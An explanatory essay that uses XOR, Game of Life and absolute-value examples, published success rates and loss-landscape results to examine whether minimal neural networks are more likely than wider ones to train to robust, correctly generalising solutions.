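# Are minimal neural networks more likely to find robust solutions than wider or deeper ones?

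## What do minimal, robust and more likely mean here?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. An older choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

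Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Some implement the rule that generated the examples, while others implement a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but fails when the inputs change. The main reason to expect small networks to be more trustworthy is that a network with just enough units for the correct rule seems to have no capacity left over for a shortcut. However, small networks often get stuck in training, and some researchers argue that large networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn simple functions anyway. Researchers use "minimal", "robust" and "more likely" in conflicting ways, so each term needs a definition before evidence can settle the question.

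### How small is minimal?

Take exclusive or (XOR): two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Fahlman, in *XOR*, a set of benchmark notes with results from the 1980s, describes the usual solution as a 2-2-1 network, meaning two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. A layer with a inputs and b units has b × (a + 1) adjustable numbers, since each unit has one weight per input and one bias. The hidden layer has 2 × 3 = 6 and the output layer has 1 × 3 = 3, so the whole network has 9. (Weight counts usually include the biases, as this one does.)

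With ReLU units, one solution is

XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is just the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|. All three biases are zero here, so a designer who forbids biases gets by with 6 weights. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) also builds XOR from two ReLU functions and gives two as the minimum possible number. That minimum holds for one hidden layer and no other connections. Allow skip connections, which run from the inputs straight to the output, and one hidden unit is enough. Allow an activation that squares its input, and the hidden layer disappears altogether:

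| What the designer allows | A solution for XOR | Hidden units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, with biases | the 2-2-1 network | 2 | 9 |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, no biases | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 2 | 6 |
| Skip connections, with biases | one hidden unit plus direct connections | 1 | 7 |
| Skip connections, ReLU, no biases | x₂ − x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 5 |
| A squaring activation, no biases | (x₁ − x₂)² | 0 | 2 |

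The word "simplest" refers to different networks in different papers. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, use it for the seven-weight version with skip connections. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) uses it for the nine-weight 2-2-1 network, the smallest in that study. The difference matters because *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996) proves that gradient training of the seven-weight sigmoid network on all four rows of the table reaches zero error in the limit with probability one, and that guarantee does not extend to the nine-weight network.

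"Represent exactly" also needs a definition. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers set the targets at 0.1 and 0.9, which their seven-weight network can match exactly. A single sigmoid unit cannot match those targets for AND, a much easier function, although it can put every output on the correct side of 0.5. For yes-or-no tasks, it is more sensible to use the looser definition that a network represents the rule if every output falls on the correct side of the threshold.

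In larger networks, what counts as minimal also depends on the kind of network allowed. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of a grid. Their task was Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies according to its own state and the number of live cells around it. They call a network with 25 weights minimal, but note in a footnote that a reviewer found a smaller one using a skip connection and a step-shaped activation. Theirs is minimal among ordinary feedforward ReLU networks. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the same layout of units but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial whose coefficients are also trainable, which raised the number of trainable parameters from 25 to 34.

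Which network is minimal can also depend on whether we count units or weights. Parity extends XOR to N inputs, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network with one hidden layer of N units can compute it, which for N = 8 takes 9 units and 81 weights, including biases. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) instead arranges XOR blocks of three units each in a tree. Doubling the number of inputs takes two copies of the old tree and one more block, so the tree has 3(N − 1) units. For N = 8 that is 21 units but only 63 weights, because each unit has just two inputs and a bias. If each layer were fully connected to the next, as an MLP requires, the tree would have 147 weights.

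A third measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the network down. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) store each weight as a fraction, so 0.1, which is 1/10, takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. They point out that a network with few or small weights is not necessarily simple, because one weight with enough digits could in principle hold an entire training corpus. Their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. A network they built by hand for nested addition formulas took 967 bits, but a search that penalised longer descriptions found a 431-bit network whose predictions on test strings were about as good. A hand-built solution therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimal size.

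A minimal network is the smallest network of a stated kind (layers, activation, biases) that can represent the task's correct rule exactly. A network of that kind with more units or weights is overparameterised, and its overcompleteness factor is how many times wider it is than the minimal network of the same depth. The factor understates the growth in weights between two widened layers, because the number of those weights grows with the square of the factor. In Springer and Kenyon's layout for one step of the Game of Life, a network with a factor of 24 has 1,681 weights, about 67 times the minimal network's 25.

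### Robust to what?

Write g for the correct rule, f for the trained network, D for the distribution of inputs in training and D′ for the distribution the network meets afterwards. At least three different quantities go by names like accuracy and robustness:

- Ordinary test accuracy is the chance that f(x) = g(x) for a fresh input x from D, the same source as the training data.
- Accuracy under distribution shift is the same chance for x drawn from D′.
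- Adversarial robustness is the chance, for x from D, that f gives the correct answer for x and for every input within some tiny distance ε of it. An adversary gets to pick the worst one.

The review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found robustness "ill-defined" across the literature and sorted most uses of the term into adversarial and natural robustness. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats small adversarial perturbations and larger distribution shifts as two very different points on one spectrum. Springer and Kenyon apply the term to changes in the weights instead of the inputs, describing the robustness of an initialisation when they flip the signs of a few weights and train again. Here, a robust solution means a trained network that stays correct under a distribution shift, which any claim of robustness must specify.

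A network trained on XOR can resist noise and adversarial changes near its training points and still be wrong farther away. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the correct answer is "true" when their signs differ. A network that answers "true" when |x₁ − x₂| exceeds 1 gets all four training points right. With noise of up to 0.2 added to each input, the difference is at most 0.4 for points with equal signs and at least 1.6 for points with opposite signs, so the network is robust to that shift. It also resists adversarial changes smaller than about 0.7, the distance from each training point to the nearest input that flips the answer. But at (3, 1) the signs agree and the difference is 2, so the network wrongly answers "true". It makes the same mistake over most of the plane where both inputs are large and positive.

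*Logical Activation Functions* (2021) reports the same failure in a trained network with two hidden ReLU units. The network joined two of the regions into a stripe, which fit the training data but did not extrapolate beyond it.

Minimality has to refer to the correct rule on all the inputs that matter, including the shifted ones, because a network sized to the training data may be too small to represent the robust solution. The two-unit network in this example is minimal for the table of four points but too small for the rule "the signs differ" over the whole plane. The correct boundary is a cross formed by the two axes. Two ReLU units cannot produce it, because either both units output zero in some wedge at the crossing point, which makes the network's output constant there, or there is no crossing. Four units suffice, for instance in |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, which is positive exactly when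 the signs differ.

### Two factors

A training run can disappoint in two ways. It may never fit the training data, or it may fit them with the wrong rule. If a run counts as robust only when it also fits the training data, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(robust) = P(fits the training data) × P(robust given that it fits).

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers similarly separated representation (whether the network can express a solution), learning (whether training will find it) and generalisation (whether the output is reasonable on inputs outside the training set). Minimality concerns representation, while the two factors concern learning and generalisation.

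The second factor can be well below one even when a network fits its training data perfectly. For example, the XOR table without its (1, 1) row fits XOR and OR equally well. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained 270 transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on data that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. Which rule a transformer learned varied with the random seed, depth and regularisation, while the recurrent networks they trained consistently learned the nesting rule.

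The case for minimal networks is about the second factor and the case against them is mostly about the first. Invented numbers show how either side can come out ahead. Suppose the minimal network fits in 20% of runs, and 90% of the fits are robust. The large network fits in 98% of runs, and everything turns on how often it picks up the shortcut:

| Network | Fits | Robust given that it fits | Robust |
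|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Large, tempting shortcut | 98% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Large, weak shortcut | 98% | 40% | 39.2% |

The two networks break even when 18% of all the large network's runs are robust, or about 18.4% of its fits. More generally, if the large network fits k times as often, the minimal network is more likely to find a robust solution only if its fits are robust more than k times as often. A minimal network that fits in 5% of runs can be robust in at most 5% of them. It is therefore less likely to find a robust solution than any network that always fits and is robust more than 5% of the time.

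That limit assumes one attempt each. A failure to fit is visible in the training error, so a practitioner can discard the run and restart. In the example, the minimal network needs five runs on average to get one that fits, and that one is robust with probability 90%, which beats the large network in both scenarios. Failure under shift is harder to screen out because it only shows on shifted inputs, which are often unavailable. If restarts are unlimited, the probability of fitting only affects how many runs are needed, and the network more likely to end up robust is the one with the higher probability of being robust once it fits. "More likely" in its plain sense means more likely per run.

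### Counting runs

A run is one training of a network from one seed, which sets the random initialisation and the order of the data. The success rate is the share of runs that end in a robust solution, or in a correct fit if the experimenters measured that instead. Average accuracy over runs is a poor substitute. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 200 seeds per size on addition and 250 on counting, and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one near failure and one near success, so an average of 50% would describe almost none of the networks.

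Success rates from a few dozen runs are rough. Springer and Kenyon's minimal Game of Life network succeeded in 3 of 64 runs, or 4.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion p from n runs, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 3 in 64 this gives about 1.6% to 12.9%, an eightfold range. Ahmed and Davis had no successes in 16 runs with the same ReLU layout, which sounds worse but is no contradiction: if the true rate were 4.7%, a batch of 16 would contain no success 46% of the time. (Their training boards also differed, so the true rates need not be equal.)

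Minimal networks are supposed to do better on the second factor, P(robust given that it fits), but for them it is harder to estimate than the first because only runs that fit provide data on it. If three runs fit and all three are robust, the 95% interval for this probability still stretches from 44% to 100%. At a fitting rate of 4.7%, collecting 100 fits takes about 2,100 runs.

Comparisons between architectures need larger samples than most papers have. To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needs about

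(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

runs per architecture. A slightly more careful formula gives 388. With 64 runs each, the smallest difference that an experimenter would detect as reliably is roughly 50% against 74%. With 16 it is 50% against something above 90%.

### What to hold equal

Even a large sample of runs can mislead if the networks differ in more than size. In an example from his notes, Fahlman trained the 2-2-1 network on XOR 100 times and restarted the 14 runs that had not finished after 40 epochs (passes through the data). With four hidden units, all 100 runs converged, the slowest in 16 epochs. But he drew the initial weights from −1 to +1 for the smaller network and from −6 to +6 for the larger one, so some or all of the difference may come from the starting scale rather than the width.

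Using the same settings at every size does not remove the problem. Springer and Kenyon drew all initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whatever the width. The spread of a sum of n such terms grows with √n, so at an overcompleteness factor of 24 the signals into the second layer start out about five times as large as in the minimal network. They also used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all widths, but a rate that suits one width may be too large or too small for another. It is fairer to tune both the learning rate and the initial scale separately for each size, with the same effort.

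Training time matters because a time limit makes slow runs count as failures. Fahlman's 14 restarted runs may have been stuck or may have needed another 20 epochs. Springer and Kenyon stopped every run after one million examples, so their success rate is the share of runs that succeeded within that limit.

The comparison also depends on which budget is held equal. Zhao and colleagues held depth fixed when they widened their transformers and width fixed when they deepened them, so the larger models had more parameters and used more computation per example. Holding total parameters equal instead tests the effect of shape, because a deeper network then has to be narrower. Holding total compute equal can strongly favour the small network. If the compute for a training step is proportional to the number of weights, one run of the 1,681-weight Game of Life network takes as much compute as 67 runs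 of the minimal one. At a success rate of 4.7% per run, the chance that at least one of those 67 succeeds is 96%, and at the bottom of the Wilson interval it is still about 66%.

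## How often does training succeed in a network of exactly the right size?

Measuring how often training succeeds in a minimal network requires a task with a known rule and a network that provably computes it. Conway's Game of Life meets both requirements. A cell with exactly three live neighbours will be alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two will keep its current state, and every other cell will be dead.

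The convolutional network of Springer and Kenyon amounts to one tiny MLP that slides across the board, one 3 × 3 patch at a time. It has nine inputs, two hidden ReLU units, a third ReLU unit that combines them and a sigmoid output unit, which makes 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 weights. They also set the weights by hand, which proves that the network can do the job. Let n be the number of live neighbours and c the state of the cell itself, 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The three ReLU units compute

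u₁ = ReLU(n + c/10 − 3)

u₂ = ReLU(n + c − 2)

v = ReLU(u₂ − 10u₁).

| Live neighbours | Dead cell: u₁, u₂, v | Live cell: u₁, u₂, v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |
| 2 | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 1, **1** |
| 3 | 0, 1, **1** | 0.1, 2, **1** |
| 4 | 1, 2, **0** | 1.1, 3, **0** |

With five or more neighbours, v stays at 0. Unit u₂ switches on when the patch holds enough live cells, and u₁ cancels it when the patch holds too many. The weight is 1/10 because, for a live cell with three neighbours, u₂ is 2 and the correction must subtract exactly 1.

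### One success in 21 runs

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size on random boards of 32 × 32 cells. They stacked copies of the one-step layers to predict several steps ahead.

| Steps ahead | Weights in the minimal network | Success rate at minimal size | Overcompleteness factor at which over half the runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.7% | 3 |
| 2 | 48 | none | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 71 to 117 | none | more than 24 |

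Where none of the 64 runs succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.7%, at 95% confidence. All networks of the same size also trained on the same stream of boards and differed only in their starting weights, so a different stream might have given a different count. For longer predictions, the four-step networks did better than the three-step ones at large factors, and Springer and Kenyon could not say whether that was noise.

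A run counted as a success only if the network learned the rule and predicted every board perfectly. This criterion is strict, since a one-step network that handles all 2⁹ = 512 possible states of a 3 × 3 patch is correct on any board of zeros and ones, whatever its size or density. But the training boards ranged from empty to full, so there were no unfamiliar patches on which a shortcut could fail. Springer and Kenyon tested no distribution shift, such as fractional cell values or training boards that lack certain patches. Their success rates therefore measure how often networks fit the rule, and leave open how likely a network that fits is to be robust.

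### The cost of one success

At 4.7%, the minimal network needs about 21 runs per success. A larger network needs fewer runs, but each of them costs more. With compute again taken as proportional to the number of weights, the cost per success is weights times runs:

- The minimal network costs 25 × 21.3 ≈ 533 per success.
- The network with a factor of 3 costs 85 × (fewer than 2), so less than 170.

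On these figures, the larger network needs at most a third as much computation as the minimal one, but the error bars are wide. The Wilson interval for the minimal network's computation runs from about 194 to 1,560, while a network that succeeded in 33 of 64 runs could need as much as 215, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

The advantage of larger networks doesn't continue indefinitely. In this layout, a one-step network with factor m has 2m² + 22m + 1 weights, or 553 at m = 12. At that size and above, even a network that never failed would take more computation per success than the minimal one. For this task and these settings, the size that takes the least computation per success is some small multiple of the minimum.

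Weights may also be the wrong unit of comparison. Networks this small are easy to train in parallel, as Springer and Kenyon did, and someone with spare hardware may care more about the number of attempts (21 against 2) than the number of arithmetic operations.

### Lucky starts and lucky boards

Springer and Kenyon tested how much success depends on the starting weights. They took the starting weights of one minimal network that had trained successfully and trained it again 128 times, each time with the sign of one randomly chosen weight flipped. About 20% of these runs failed. More than half failed when they flipped four to six signs, and about 36% failed when they shifted every weight by a random amount of up to 0.25.

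They read this as extreme sensitivity to the starting point, but the same numbers support a milder reading. After one sign flip, about 80% of the runs still succeeded, which is 17 times the rate from a random start. Good starting points, or at least this one, seem to have many others nearby that also work. Flipping one sign in the finished solution did much more harm. About 90% of those networks failed to recover with further training, so they were hardly better off than networks starting from scratch.

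The success rate also depended on the training boards. In the main experiment, Springer and Kenyon drew a new density (the chance that a cell is alive) between 0 and 1 for each board. When they instead fixed the density at 0.35, the minimal network's success rate rose to 14%, about double the rate at 0.40 and triple the rate at 0.30.

A plausible reason is the temptation to answer "dead". With densities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, every neighbour count from 0 to 8 is equally common. Three live neighbours therefore turn up 1/9 of the time, and a live cell with two neighbours 1/9 × 3/10 of the time, so only about 14% of cells are alive at the next step. A network that always answers "dead" is right on the other 86%, and some of the failed networks ended up doing just that. At a fixed density d, ignoring the edges of the board, the share of cells alive at the next step is

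28d³(1 − d)⁵(3 − d),

which peaks at 37% near d = 0.36. Springer and Kenyon, whose boards have a border of dead cells, put the peak at 0.38 and suggest that training works best there.

This explains why a well-chosen density beats the mixture, but not why the best range is so narrow. Between densities of 0.30 and 0.40, the formula's value only varies between 34% and 37%, while the success rate changed threefold. A density of 0.40 is also closer to the supposed optimum than 0.35 is, yet it succeeded half as often. Some of the spike may be chance. If each rate comes from 128 runs, as the rates for the doubled network do, the difference between 14% and 7% falls just short of the usual significance threshold, even before correcting for the number of densities tested.

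### The same network with better settings

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, compared ten training algorithms on a network of minimal size. They dropped the final sigmoid unit, which left 23 weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm and trained 100 networks per setting. They also compared ReLU in the first layer with tanh, which is S-shaped like the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1.

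Finally, they compared two kinds of training data. One was a fresh random board at every step, with 38% of cells alive. The other was a single 64 × 64 board that they designed by hand, filling a quarter of it with informative patterns and mirroring that quarter horizontally and vertically. The results with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, were:

| Task | First-layer activation | Random boards | One designed board |
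|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 23 weights | ReLU | 24% | 25% |
| One step, 23 weights | tanh | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps, the same 23 weights used twice | ReLU | 8% | 25% |
| Two steps, the same 23 weights used twice | tanh | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, 46 separate weights | ReLU | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps, 46 separate weights | tanh | 15% | 68% |

The one-step rate for a minimal ReLU network is five times what Springer and Kenyon found, and with tanh most runs succeed. These rates are slightly flattering, because Bibin and Dereventsov picked the best of seven learning rates on the same random boards that they then used for the reported runs. But that kind of selection can't turn 5% into 89%. A low success rate is evidently not a fixed property of minimal networks. (Ahmed and Davis went further in the same direction with their trainable polynomial activations.)

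The compute comparison changes too. At an 89% success rate, the minimal tanh network trains about 23/0.89 ≈ 26 weights per success. A network with a factor of 3 has 85 weights, so it trains at least 85 per success. If runs are equally long, no wider network in this layout can use less compute per success. The compute argument for extra width in the Game of Life therefore depends on using ReLU and on the settings that Springer and Kenyon chose.

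The one-step rates also varied considerably with the training algorithm. On random boards, they ranged from 3% to 24% with ReLU and from 47% to 92% with tanh. The designed board usually raised the rate, but with tanh and the Adafactor algorithm, it lowered it from 92% to 69%.

In the two-step results, the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Using the same 23 weights for both steps worked far better than giving each step its own, even though separate weights double the total. Sharing weights builds in the fact that both steps follow the same rule. The 2% success rate for separate ReLU weights is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's zero, since a batch of 64 runs would contain no successes 27% of the time if the true rate were 2%. Bibin and Dereventsov had no successes at three or more steps in any setting they tried.

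Bibin and Dereventsov counted a run as successful if the network was right on every cell of 100 random boards, each 100 × 100. They deliberately left many of the 512 patches off the designed board, so the random boards are a modest distribution shift for networks trained on it. The successful networks were also right on the patches they had not seen. The paper does not separate failed runs that never fitted the designed board from those that fitted it but made errors on other boards, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a network that fits the designed board is also right on the random ones.

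Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies width, depth, activation, skip connections, dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's signals within a batch of examples) on one task and counts the robust runs for each combination. Such an experiment would settle most of this. Springer and Kenyon varied width and depth, while Bibin and Dereventsov varied activation and data. A LessWrong post, *investigating basin volume with xor networks*, reports training slightly oversized XOR networks, but only 20 times and without varying the other choices.

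### Why exact-size networks get stuck

The network with a factor of 3 succeeded in over half its runs, far more often than three separate minimal networks would. If each of those has a 4.7% chance, at least one of them succeeds only 13% of the time. Extra width therefore seems to do more than provide more attempts inside one network, which is the idea behind the lottery ticket hypothesis that Springer and Kenyon cite. The wider network's units can combine in many more ways than three separate networks can, and they can also help each other during training.

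In the minimal Game of Life network, all information about the board has to pass through v. If v's two incoming weights and its bias are all negative, v is zero on every patch. A ReLU that outputs zero everywhere has zero gradient, so training can't fix it. At least one random start in eight has this defect. With a factor of 3, there are three such units, each with six incoming weights and a bias, and the chance that all 21 numbers are negative is one in two million. This defect can't account for a failure rate of 95%, but it shows how one bad unit can make a network with no spare units fail. It may also partly explain why tanh does better, since tanh units send both positive and negative signals to v.

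Other failures are harder to see. Researchers study them by training a student network on labels generated by a fixed teacher network. If the student has as many units as the teacher, an exact fit exists, but training can still end in a spurious local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists further away.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, counted how often training succeeds. Their networks add up the outputs of k ReLU units without biases, and the teacher's units point in directions perpendicular to one another. The inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. They computed the error over this whole distribution instead of a finite sample and trained until the gradient was nearly zero, so neither a shortage of data nor a time limit can explain the failures. They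 trained 1,000 times at each size and confirmed the local minima with a computer-assisted proof.

| Units in the teacher | Stuck runs, student of the same size | Stuck runs, student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Exact-size students with fewer than six units always seemed to find the solution. With two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima, though they only tried students of up to 20 units. Small exact-size networks can therefore train reliably, but failures quickly become more common as the task grows. Adding one or two units prevents most of these failures, a much smaller increase than the factor of 3 or 4 in the Game of Life.

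The stuck networks come close to the solution. In the smallest example, with six inputs and six units, the teacher computes ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₆). Five of the student's units nearly match their targets, each with a weight of 0.99 on the correct input. The sixth points the wrong way, with a weight of −0.60 on x₁, and the other five compensate with a weight of 0.31 each on x₁. The remaining error is about 2.5% of the error from a constant guess.

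This kind of near miss is bad for robustness. If x₁ = 1 and the other inputs are zero, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 5 × 0.308 = 1.54. If x₁ = −1 instead, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 0.60. Safran and Shamir did not test such a shift in inputs, but these outputs follow from the weights they published. A practitioner who accepts a 2.5% error would get a network whose errors cancel on typical inputs but not on unusual ones.

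Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that this pattern holds generally in the same kind of network. Exact-size students get trapped at a discrete set of error levels, each corresponding to the number of units that point the wrong way. The correctly placed units compensate for the misplaced ones, so training no longer pushes the misplaced ones to turn round. For a teacher with 17 units, they simulated training from 10,000 random starts. Adding two units to the student was enough to bring the final error close to zero in most cases.

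### What a spare unit changes

In a network stuck in a local minimum, we can split one unit, with incoming weights w, into two copies with incoming weights w/2. Since ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z), the output is unchanged. But the copies can now move apart, to w/2 + δ and w/2 − δ. Their effects on the output cancel to first order but not to second order, so the wider network can change in ways that the original could not. If the error falls in one of these new directions, the old minimum has become a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error can still decrease.

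In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved that, in the setting of the earlier experiments, adding a single unit turns a non-global minimum into a saddle. But the wider network can also have new minima that are not copies of the smaller network's, which is why students with one extra unit still got stuck in 49.1% of runs at the largest size. Huang and colleagues likewise found that extra width destabilises the minima with few misplaced units, while some minima with more misplaced units can survive.

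For some teachers, no amount of extra width removes every spurious minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°, for which students of every width from three upwards have a spurious minimum. Splitting a unit doesn't help here, because moving the copies apart doesn't reduce the loss. Adding a trainable linear skip connection from the inputs to the output removes the spurious minima. Since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, the connection can fit the linear half and leave the units with a simpler problem. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, non-negative output weights and a teacher whose units all lie in one plane. It doesn't show how often training would end in a spurious minimum.

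Units can also be wasted by duplicating each other. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks without biases and found that 10% to 30% of runs ended with a duplicate hidden unit, so the network computed no more than a smaller one could. An overparameterised network has spare units, but an exact-size network with a duplicate has one too few. Adding biases eliminated almost all of these cases.

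The main finding of Martinelli and colleagues is a trap that is easy to mistake for a local minimum. The incoming weights of two units grow more and more alike, while their output weights head for plus and minus infinity. Write the incoming weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where ε is half the distance between them and Δ its direction. With output weights of a/2ε and −a/2ε, the pair contributes

(a/2ε) · [σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)],

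where σ is the activation function. As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of σ. (The pair can also supply the output of one ordinary unit on top.) The error keeps falling along this channel, but the slope shrinks with ε³, so training appears to have stopped.

The function at the end of a channel can be useful. In one toy example it was the best possible fit, because the two available units could not match the target with finite weights. A minimal network by definition has an exact solution with finite weights, so the function at the end of a channel can at best fit equally well. Martinelli and colleagues found channels in networks of many shapes, so channels alone don't explain why exact-size networks do worse. Martinelli and colleagues used smooth activations such as tanh and left ReLU as an open question, so nobody yet knows whether any of Springer and Kenyon's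 failed runs were in a channel.

### An early warning from 1996

The idea that oversized networks can do better is much older than these explanations. In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) used an MLP teacher with 20 inputs, ten hidden tanh units and one output. They trained students with 10 to 50 hidden units on 2,000 examples, ten runs per size, with no technique to prevent overfitting. Students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on the training data and on new inputs from the same distribution. With 20,000 examples the result was the same. With only 200, every size did poorly, but students with 30 units had the lowest test error and students smaller than the teacher did even worse.

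No student of any size reached zero error, so by a strict count every run failed, though the wider networks had lower error. The wider networks also used more compute, since every network received 500,000 weight updates and each update takes about four times as much computation in a 40-unit network as in a ten-unit one. With 20,000 examples, the benefit of width shrank when Lawrence and colleagues compared the best run at each size instead of the average, and they expected it to vanish with enough restarts. They believed the larger students generalised better only because they trained better. If the ten-unit networks had reached zero training error, Lawrence and colleagues would have expected every larger network to generalise worse.

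## If a minimal network fits its training data, is it correct elsewhere?

Lawrence and colleagues expected extra units to do harm once training works, because a small network can produce fewer functions than a large one. If the training data exclude every function the small network can produce except the correct rule, any run that fits the data has found that rule, whatever the training algorithm, seed or learning rate.

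Let F be the set of functions that an architecture can produce, g the correct rule, S the training inputs and R the inputs after the shift. The training data identify g if every function in F that agrees with g on S also agrees with g on R. In that case, P(robust given that it fits) is 1. Widening a network can only enlarge F, since the wider network can copy the smaller one by setting the output weights of its extra units to zero. Extra width can therefore stop the data from identifying g. If the data identify g at any width, they also do so at minimal width, but they may not identify it even there.

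### Two units for |x|

The absolute value function is a convenient test because we can work out every exact fit by hand. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs at least two of them to match |x| perfectly for every x between −1 and 1, because a single ReLU gives a function that is flat on one side, while |x| slopes on both.

Without biases, each unit computes a multiple of either ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x), so the whole network computes

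f(x) = p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x)

for some slopes p and q. Fitting |x| forces both slopes to be 1, which makes the network correct for every x. Two training examples, one on each side of zero, would be enough. Near misses are harmless too: if a slope is off by 1%, the output is off by 1% at x = 3 and at x = 3,000,000.

With biases, two units can also compute

f(x) = ReLU(1.5 − x) − 1.5 + 2·ReLU(x).

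| x | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(1.5 − x) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| f(x) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | **2.5** | **4.5** |

Over the training range, the first unit is always on and, together with the output bias, contributes −x. The second unit bends the line upwards at zero. At x = 1.5 the first unit switches off, and beyond that point the network's output rises twice as fast as it should.

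The number 1.5 is arbitrary, since ReLU(c − x) − c + 2·ReLU(x) fits the training data perfectly for any c of at least 1 and is wrong when x is greater than c. The only other exact fits are three similar families and |x| itself. Whether a network from one of these families is robust depends on the stated shift. If the new inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3, a network with c = 1.5 is wrong on a quarter of them, while one with c = 3 is right on all of them.

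The wrong fits are also more numerous, in the sense that they have more dimensions. In a correct fit, the network's seven weights can vary in only two dimensions, one per unit, by scaling up the unit's incoming weight and scaling down its outgoing weight to match. Wrong fits have a third dimension, the choice of c. However, training doesn't pick at random from the exact fits. For instance, many programs start all biases at zero, which is their value in the correct solution.

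This network has only the two units it needs to implement the correct rule, but it can still learn a shortcut by using the same units with different weights.

### A spare unit, and what the bias does

The correct network without biases, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), becomes wrong for x > 1 if we add a third unit with a bias, ReLU(x − 1). This unit outputs zero everywhere on [−1, 1], so it doesn't change the network's output on any training example. At x = 3 it adds 2, so the network outputs 5 instead of 3.

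Training can't repair this, because a silent ReLU has no gradient. Silent units are also common: if a unit's incoming weight and bias come from the same bell curve around zero, it starts out silent on [−1, 1] one time in four. (A penalty on large weights would help, because it would shrink the silent unit's weights towards zero.)

The third unit can be inactive on the training data but active elsewhere only because it has a bias. A unit without a bias switches on or off at zero, so it can't be inactive on both sides of zero unless it is inactive everywhere. Even with a thousand units, a network without biases computes p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x), and if it fits training points on both sides of zero, it is correct everywhere. For |x|, leaving out the biases guarantees that a network that fits such points is correct elsewhere, while minimal size does not.

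Leaving out biases works only because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies |x| by the same number. The output of a ReLU network without biases always scales this way, so such a network couldn't represent |x| − 1 or x². The training data also have to include both positive and negative inputs. If they only cover [0, 1], ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x) fits for any q, so even the two-unit network without biases can be wrong on every negative input.

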